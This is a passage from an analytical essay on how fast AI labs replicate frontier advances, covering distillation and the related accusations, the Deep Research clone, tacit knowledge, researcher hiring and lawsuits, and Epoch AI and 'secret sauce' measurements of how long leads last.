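|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The losses depend a lot on the test. The smallest model keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, which is much harder. On GPQA it scores 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. The 32-billion-parameter model keeps about nine tenths of R1's AIME score with a twentieth of the stored parameters. It looks almost as large as R1 in this table, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that stores 671 billion parameters in total.

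These results probably overstate how well distillation works for copying a rival, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, and could see all of its reasoning. Epoch AI says in a note that DeepSeek used R1's full probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes training the smaller models on R1's reasoning, which is text rather than probabilities.

Distillation also worked much better than reinforcement learning on a model of this size. In DeepSeek's and ByteDance's experiments, reinforcement learning alone took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model no higher than 50% on AIME, while training on R1's answers took it to 72.6%. A team with a modest base model could therefore gain more by training on a stronger model's answers than by using reinforcement learning itself.

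Epoch AI's estimate that distillation makes compute go several times further rests on three comparisons. The distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute than usual for their GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less for their MATH scores. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI distilled from a larger model, probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

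These figures are hard to combine because one measures compute, another tokens and the third parameters. They also leave out the cost of making the teacher model, which a developer copying it doesn't have to pay. Epoch AI considers its own estimate a weak guess and doubts that the saving makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

### OpenAI's suspicions about R1

When R1 came out in January 2025, journalists reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied this in its replies to the referees of its *Nature* paper, according to *Scientific American*.

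Answers from OpenAI's models did get into DeepSeek's pretraining data through ordinary web pages. Almost any laboratory that has collected web pages since ChatGPT's release has probably learned a little from OpenAI in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* denies that the company added any of these answers on purpose in the final phase of pretraining. It also says the data contained a lot of worked reasoning, which helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to build on.

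Two outside experts found the denial fairly convincing. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that replications by other labs suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

Tunstall's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on trusting DeepSeek, which hasn't published its full training data. OpenAI also hid o1's chains of thought, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have downloaded them. R1 therefore counts as a replication of the method, though DeepSeek may have had indirect help with the base model.

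### Anthropic's accusations

The accusations of 2026 are more specific. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use anywhere.

The volumes differ enormously. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert.

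| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | 130 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding, data analysis and vision | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |

DeepSeek's share, 1.5 billion tokens, is less than 1% of the total. DeepSeek had used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models, so 1.5 billion could hardly explain the general ability of its main models. But Lambert thinks that about 130 billion tokens, MiniMax's share, could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

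Volume is a crude measure, though. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grade may be a few tokens long, but it can be more useful than a page of text if a program can't check the answer. The count also includes only the exchanges that Anthropic detected.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest, since it competes with all three companies and campaigns for limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part"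 on American models, and so doesn't show that the limits have failed.

Many people were unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books to train Claude. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three laboratories at that point.

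Even if the accusations are entirely true, they don't explain how R1 and Kimi k1.5 matched o1, because Claude had no reasoning mode until 24 February 2025, five weeks after both models came out.

### The dispute widens

In September 2026, Anthropic made further accusations, attributing more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic said Moonshot had passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept them as training data. This happened with nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of something similar, and SenseTime, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude transcripts from outside data vendors.

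If the claim about Kimi is right, anyone who tested the model through Moonshot's own service might have been testing Claude some of the time. Testers can avoid this with open-weight models by running the weights themselves.

On 8 September, American government agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked a core group of the accounts involved to people connected with Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* also reports, citing anonymous sources, that the newest DeepSeek and Moonshot models relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Nobody has published logs or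 training data that would confirm that report.

Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, IBTimes UK reports. The Chinese government has rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

American companies may also train on rivals' outputs. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Some analysts look for copying by comparing which words different models overuse. Epoch AI says one such comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's, but it isn't sure how much weight to give this kind of evidence.

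Several Chinese laboratories probably did collect rivals' outputs on a large scale, given the number of specific reports. How much their models gained is unknown, and EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't measure it. A Chinese model from 2026 that quickly matches an American one should count as weaker evidence of its makers' abilities than R1, because DeepSeek published a method that others could test.

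### What a copier still has to build

A lab can use a rival's model to write questions for reinforcement learning and grade the answers, but it still has to run the training. To train agents, it also has to build the software environments in which they practice tasks. Epoch AI therefore doubts that distillation alone can explain how models learn to reason across a wide range of tasks.

Huang and colleagues' claim that a student can never surpass its teacher is roughly true of pure imitation, but a developer can follow imitation with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR, for example, began as the smallest distilled model in the table above and improved a lot with reinforcement learning. It was still far below R1, but a larger student trained the same way could surpass its teacher.

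Copiers also have to wait until they can use the teacher model. The wait may be short, since Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But a leading laboratory can keep its best model private or make it harder to copy. Anthropic said in 2026 that early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%, IBTimes UK reports. If that is right, laboratories that depended on Claude should start to fall further behind, unless they can switch to another teacher. The reported move to GPT-6 Astra would be such a switch, so these laboratories' progress may never clearly show how much they depended on copying.

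### Copying Deep Research in a day

A company can also copy a rival's product without training a model. In early February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, which searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. Engineers at Hugging Face gave themselves 24 hours to reproduce it. They wrote a program that lets a language model plan its work, write code, and use a simple text browser and a file reader, both from a Microsoft project.

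Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports that its copy of OpenAI's Deep Research scored 55.15% on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of searching and reasoning. OpenAI's product had scored 67.36%. Hugging Face said that full parity would take more work, and the 12-point gap contradicts the claim in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* that the copy had already matched the original.

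The copy also ran on OpenAI's own o1, according to AlternativeTo's *Hugging Face releases open source rival to challenge OpenAI's Deep Research agent*. The original used a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face therefore relied on OpenAI for the model, the hardest part, and reproduced only the surrounding program in a day. Good engineering of that program still mattered a lot. When the engineers had the model write its actions in a standard data format instead of code, the score fell to 33%.

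The idea for the product was not rare either. *Agents Go Deep* notes that Google had launched a similar tool with the same name in December 2024, and that an open program called gpt-researcher had been doing this kind of search since 2023. It also reports that the best previous score on GAIA was 63.64%, less than four percentage points below OpenAI's.

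## Researchers who change employers

The leading AI companies often hire from one another, and recruits bring their know-how with them. Rivals may therefore match a method quickly even if only a few dozen people know how to make it work, so fast replication may not mean that key researchers are plentiful.

Hiring explains fast replication only if the know-how is hard to get any other way and the people who have it arrive before the follower releases its model.

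### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The best-known study of tacit knowledge, the kind that is hard to write down, is about the TEA laser. Gas lasers become more powerful at higher pressure, but an electric current tends to cross dense gas as a single spark instead of spreading evenly. The TEA laser avoids this by using electrical pulses too short for a spark to form. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

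In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the TEA laser spread to seven British laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

Collins later explained one of the missing details to Physics Today. The circuit diagram showed a wire running from a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how short the wire had to be. People who had only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. The current then rose too slowly for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor next to the electrode.

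The experts did not fully understand the laser either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that it always published enough to show it had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins writes that nobody succeeded in building the laser with help from a middleman who had not built one himself.

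Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian physicists' measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge (Collins, 2001).

But the laser study only partly supports the idea that know-how spreads through hiring. Only four of the 12 knowledge transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the other eight. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser, so an experienced group could build one largely by itself.

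Tacit knowledge probably slows copying less in AI than it did with lasers. A program can be copied exactly, and if a developer publishes its code and settings, they include the details equivalent to the length of the laser's wire. Even when DeepSeek left an important setting out of its R1 paper, ByteDance and Tsinghua University made up for the omission in two months by running experiments. Judging what to do when a very large training run goes wrong is closer to Collins's case, because few people get to practise it.

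### Job moves and California law

Patents give some evidence of what a company gains from a new recruit, because they cite the earlier inventions they build on. Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal, in *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), estimated that after a company hires an inventor, it uses that person's earlier inventions about 219% more than it otherwise would. Almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own past work, and their share of it fell slowly over time. So the inventors brought their knowledge with them, but their colleagues were slow to absorb it. If AI is similar, a laboratory that hires one expert in a method gains the method but few people who could replace that expert.

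Citations are a rough measure, and most AI laboratories keep their best methods secret instead of patenting them. The finding is still some of the better evidence for pool scarcity.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, makes such moves easy. Since 1872 it has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Some other states let an employer argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use its secrets. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), California rejects this argument, so a company has to show that its rival acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

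Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often than inventors in states that kept their bans. The drop was larger for inventors with narrow specialisms, who have few possible employers outside their own field.

An 8% change is not large, though, and California's law can't be the whole reason for its job-hopping. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer reported in 2006 that people in the computer industry changed jobs more often in California than in computer clusters elsewhere, but that Californians in other industries did not, even though the same law covers them.

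Longer restrictions could matter more when methods spread within months. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year. All six early followers of o1 released a reasoning model in under six months.

### Anthropic and Mistral

The clearest examples of researchers taking know-how to a new employer are the companies they founded after leaving leading laboratories. Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in early 2021. Six of the founders had co-written the GPT-3 paper: Amodei, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Brown was the paper's first author, and Kaplan and McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws that justified building GPT-3. By December 2021 Anthropic was publishing experiments on its own 52-billion-parameter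 language model.

Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to found Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked on LLaMA at Meta. Mensch was a lead author of DeepMind's study of how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. On 27 September, about five months after its founding, Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters and reported that it beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark tested. The paper describing the model lists 18 authors, four of whom are also listed on the LLaMA paper.

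New companies rarely move this fast, and the founders' experience is the obvious explanation. Anthropic and Mistral were largely made up of people who had led the field elsewhere, though a release-date table would list them as two more groups that caught up. Both companies count against step 2 of the argument from replication, that rivals match an advance without its originators.

A lab doesn't always need to hire a model's creators to build a similar one. Naver, Baidu and AI21 Labs all built models of GPT-3's type without its authors. OpenAI also lost much of the team behind GPT-3 and still released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the people who left were valuable to the company but not indispensable.

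Leading laboratories also gain when researchers change employers. Epoch AI points out that researchers have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, but also from smaller laboratories to larger ones, and especially from universities to companies with more compute. Hiring may spread methods quickly without helping the followers close the gap.

### The xAI lawsuits

On 28 August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li had sold about $7 million of its shares, resigned three days later and then admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok models. A judge temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer.

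In September xAI sued OpenAI as well. Eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer, and xAI alleged that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code or other confidential material. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

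Lin dismissed the revised case for good on 15 June, The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports. In July xAI told the court it would appeal. The dismissal still stood on 30 September, when a federal judge refused to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees. The judge ruled that xAI's claims had fallen short but weren't "objectively specious", according to Konnath's *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (2026).

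We can't infer much from OpenAI's victory about how much its new staff taught it. Lin held that asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). An engineer who remembers which experiments failed can pass on a lot of useful knowledge without taking a file. Mondaq adds that outsiders can hardly ever tell whether a finished model uses a particular piece of stolen code. So courts are unlikely to produce good evidence of how much recruits teach a new employer unless a case gets far enough for the companies to hand over internal records.

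### Who had hired from OpenAI before matching o1

Reasoning models allow a better test of whether hiring explains fast replication. If it does, each early follower should have hired someone who had worked on o1 before its matching model came out. OpenAI names 21 people as foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research and seven as its leaders. As far as public reports show, none of the 28 joined any of the six early followers in time. The best-known departure was Ilya Sutskever, who left in May 2024 and started his own company.

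Several of the followers did have other people with experience at OpenAI. The table lists the followers in the order they released their models.

| Follower | Relevant staff who had already joined |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None publicly known |
| Alibaba | None publicly known |
| Google | Jack Rae, a leader of its reasoning work, who had been at OpenAI in early 2023 |
| Moonshot AI | None publicly known |
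| xAI | Founders who had worked at OpenAI before 2023 |
| Anthropic | Its own founders, then Jan Leike (May 2024) and John Schulman (August 2024) |

Leike, Schulman and several people who went on to build o1 had co-written OpenAI's 2023 paper on grading each step of a model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore had inside knowledge of closely related work before OpenAI announced o1. If Anthropic did reimplement reasoning models within two weeks, as Epoch AI has heard, that knowledge may be part of the reason.

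xAI had another source of expertise. One of its founders, Yuhuai Wu, had co-written the 2022 paper on STaR, an early method for training models on their own successful reasoning, and that paper's first author, Eric Zelikman, joined xAI in 2024. These people were scarce experts too, but they had learned the method through published research.

The order of release doesn't fit the hiring explanation. DeepSeek and Alibaba released first, with no former OpenAI staff that we know of, and Anthropic released last despite having the most. Anthropic could have been ahead internally, but hiring still wouldn't explain how the Chinese companies kept up.

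Job moves are also too slow to explain six followers in 165 days. Suppose 25 people know a method, 15% of them leave each year, and each leaver is equally likely to join any of six rivals. Over 165 days about 1.7 people leave, and each rival has a 25% chance of hiring at least one of them. The chance that all six rivals hire someone is about one in 4,500. If the period instead starts in November 2023, when news of OpenAI's Q* project became public, the chance rises to a little under 3%.

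DeepSeek is the follower whose progress is hardest to explain by hiring from other labs. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that it recruited doctoral students and new or recent graduates from top Chinese universities. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half of those they could trace had studied and worked only in China, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but that his company could perhaps develop such people itself.

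DeepSeek's staff seem much more likely to have built up their own tacit knowledge, while applying reinforcement learning to maths, than to have got it from someone who knew how o1 worked. They had been doing that work for at least seven months when OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek also spent time on tree search and on grading individual steps before abandoning both, and someone who knew how o1 worked could probably have spared it at least some of that effort. Still, one informed person might be enough to pass on the knowledge, and researchers with an American affiliation could have useful friends.

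Conversations between researchers are harder to rule out, because nobody records them. Epoch AI lists gossip as one way that methods spread, and two thirds of the transfers on Collins's map needed no long-term move. Researchers from rival laboratories in San Francisco go to the same parties and sometimes share houses. Hearing "we gave up on search" could save a rival months of work without anyone changing jobs. But gossip should help companies in San Francisco more than those in Hangzhou or Beijing, so, like job changes, it does not easily explain the order of release.

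### Meta before and after its hiring

Meta's experience is the best evidence for the view that hiring matters. In early 2025 it had far more chips than DeepSeek, and anyone could download R1 and read how DeepSeek had trained it. Yet the Llama 4 models Meta released that April had no reasoning mode and disappointed many users. Some people accused Meta of training the models on benchmark questions, which one of its AI executives denied, according to Fortune (2026).

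Meta had also been losing people. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three of the first LLaMA paper's 14 authors still worked there.

Zuckerberg responded with the most expensive hiring campaign in the industry's history. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offering packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Andrew Tulloch, who had initially turned Meta down, joined a few months later.

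Five of the 21 foundational contributors to o1 moved to Meta that summer: Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung, Trapit Bansal, Hongyu Ren and Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of the new laboratory. Jack Rae joined Meta from Google. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told his staff in a memo that the departures felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something" (Kopytoff, 2025, *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*).

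About nine months later, on 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which had reasoning modes. *Life After Llama* reports that it placed fourth on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis said that Meta had closed the gap with the frontier in a single release, but the model did worse at longer work tasks. The Decoder reports that it scored 1,427 points on a test of these, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. If the points work like chess ratings, judges would prefer Muse Spark's work to GPT-5.4's about one time in five. Meta released version 1.1 in July.

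The timing fits the hiring explanation. Meta fell behind even though it had the chips, the published papers and R1's weights, and it caught up some months after people who had built o1 joined. If compute or published methods were all a laboratory needed, Llama 4 should have been much better.

But a lot else changed between the two models. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $115–135 billion that year. Some of this went on chips that the new researchers could use for experiments and the old team could not. Meta has not said how much compute it used for Muse Spark, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new researchers from that of the additional chips.

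One of Meta's own figures seems to avoid part of this problem. Meta says its new pretraining recipe matches Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. A bigger final training run can't produce that saving, but a bigger budget can pay for the experiments that lead to it. Meta estimated the figure from a scaling law fitted to a series of small models, and outsiders have not checked it.

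Meta would have become more efficient anyway with another year to work. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Over the 12 months between the two releases, that would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.8, leaving a factor of at least 3.5 to explain. Llama 4 was already behind when it came out, so some of the remaining gain may come from methods that DeepSeek and others had published and Meta hadn't yet adopted. Bloomberg also reported in December 2025 that Meta was using rivals' open-weight models to help train its next model.

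Another reason for caution is that Meta hired these people because Llama 4 had gone badly. Llama 3.1 had been competitive with the best models in July 2024, after several of the original LLaMA authors had left. If Llama 4 went badly partly because of bad luck or bad management, the next model would probably have been better even with the same staff. The reorganisation also gave the new team Zuckerberg's close attention and a clear claim on Meta's chips, which Google's researchers had lacked before GPT-3.

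I still think the new staff probably explain a good part of Meta's recovery, because its earlier failure is hard to attribute to a lack of money or public information.

OpenAI lost almost a quarter of o1's foundational contributors to Meta in one summer, but nine months later its GPT-5.4 was still well ahead of Muse Spark on that test of work tasks. This makes it harder to argue that these particular people were irreplaceable. Meta gained a lot of know-how, but OpenAI still had many people who had learned it alongside those who left.

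## How long leads last and how much compute explains

The earlier cases are famous breakthroughs and may not be typical. Averages over many models give a better idea of how long a lead usually lasts. With enough models, one can also try to estimate how much of a lead comes from compute and how much from know-how that rivals lack.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because a test that is hard enough for current models is far too hard for those of three years ago. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models of different ages on one scale by combining their results on many benchmarks. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

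score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a is 0.2, a model whose capability is 10 points above the difficulty gets 88%, and one 10 points below gets 12%. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and fits the other values to all the results at once. Two models needn't have taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

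GPT-4 held the top place for a year. The lead then changed hands seven times in 20 months, going by release dates and Epoch AI's scores. It passed to Anthropic in March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus), OpenAI in May (GPT-4o), Anthropic in June (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), OpenAI in September (o1-preview), Google in March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), OpenAI in April (o3) and Google in November (Gemini 3 Pro).

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Epoch AI's October 2025 edition of the index put Google's June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro two points ahead of o3. A later edition put o3 half a point ahead, although neither model had changed. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were 0.05 points apart, and the margin of error on each score was several points.

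The frequent changes in the lead are evidence that no single company's team of researchers is indispensable to staying near the frontier. They aren't evidence against a shortage of such researchers overall, because all three companies recruit from the same pool.

### How far behind the followers are

Better evidence comes from developers outside that circle. Epoch AI has used the index to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and how far Chinese models trail American ones. The two comparisons overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, has newer results on hacking and on a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

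| Who trails whom | Measure | Period | Lag by release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1–5.3) |
| Open-weight behind closed | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese behind American | ECI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed | AISI's hacking tests | June 2026 | 4–7 months |
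| Open-weight behind closed | IKEA assembly test | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 behind closed | Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher actual score, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was eight points, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so six months is probably closer to the truth than four.

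The longest Chinese lag was the 14 months it took to match GPT-4, which DeepSeek-V2 did in May 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, also took a long time to beat. The first Chinese model to score higher may have been Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, by less than a point.

Up to 2025, Chinese models trailed by twice as long as open-weight models did. One reason is that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed model in July 2024. Another is that Epoch AI averaged the Chinese lag over days, which gives long waits more weight, but averaged the open-weight lag over levels of capability, so the true difference is probably smaller.

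Epoch AI gives two reasons why all these lags may be underestimates. Leading laboratories don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers can't have seen. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were about four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both gaps were smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. Part of the difference between public and private benchmarks could come from the testing, because people who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly.

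In AISI's tests, how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones depended on the type of task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), matched a closed model from four months earlier on short, narrow hacking tasks and one from seven months earlier on long exercises in breaking into a simulated network. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so they seem to have narrowed the gap in hacking. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it well behind the strongest closed American models.

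The lag in months can also understate the gap that users notice. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from three and a half months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

### Equal scores and different methods

Two models with the same score may be very different. The index averages many tests, so strong mathematics can offset weak factual knowledge. One developer may also have invented a method, while another copied it from a paper or distilled a rival's model.

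Models with similar scores may also have used very different amounts of compute. Kimi K2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 are less than a point apart on the index, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train.

A laboratory may also know everything the leader knows and still score lower because it has fewer chips. A seven-month lag could therefore mean that the laboratory is seven months behind in knowledge, or that it knows as much but has less compute. Telling these apart requires measuring compute as well as scores.

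### The search for a secret sauce

The most thorough attempt to do this is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They use "secret sauce" to mean anything that lets one company consistently get better results than others from the same compute, such as better data, better engineering or a stronger model to learn from.

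Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. If y is a model's score after subtracting what it would get by guessing, their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε.

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. Mertens and colleagues use it because a percentage can't rise above 100, whereas log-odds rise roughly in a straight line as compute multiplies. The terms on the right are:

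- **β₀**, a constant that sets the starting level.
- **β log₁₀(c)**, the effect of training compute c. They estimate β at 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would score 69%.
- **δ_t**, shared progress. This is how much better models from period t do than models from the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) with the same compute, whoever made them.
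- **ν_j**, the company effect. This is how much better company j's models do than those of small developers, given the same compute and period.
- **ε**, whatever is left over and peculiar to one model.

One can convert each effect into an equivalent amount of compute. If shared progress adds δ to the log-odds, it is worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(δ/β).

For the last period, δ is 0.692, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692/0.789)) as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

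The same conversion gives each company's advantage over small developers:

| Company | Company effect (standard error) | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 times |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60 times |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 times |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 times |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 times |
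| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 times |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 times |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2 times |

These advantages are large, but the table probably doesn't rank the companies by skill. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are nearly as big as the effects, so we can't tell from the data whether they have any advantage over small developers. Microsoft and Nvidia rank highest, but the figures leave out the compute for larger models that they relied on. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and Nvidia made some of its small models by cutting down large ones.

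Models from the same company also differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, period and company, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning may explain the difference.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, and almost half remains unexplained. Company effects explain between 14% and 34%, depending on the models included. Among 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%.

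At the frontier, compute seems to matter much more. Mertens and colleagues compare the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and the equation divides the rise like this:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |
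| Total, before rounding | +2.5 |

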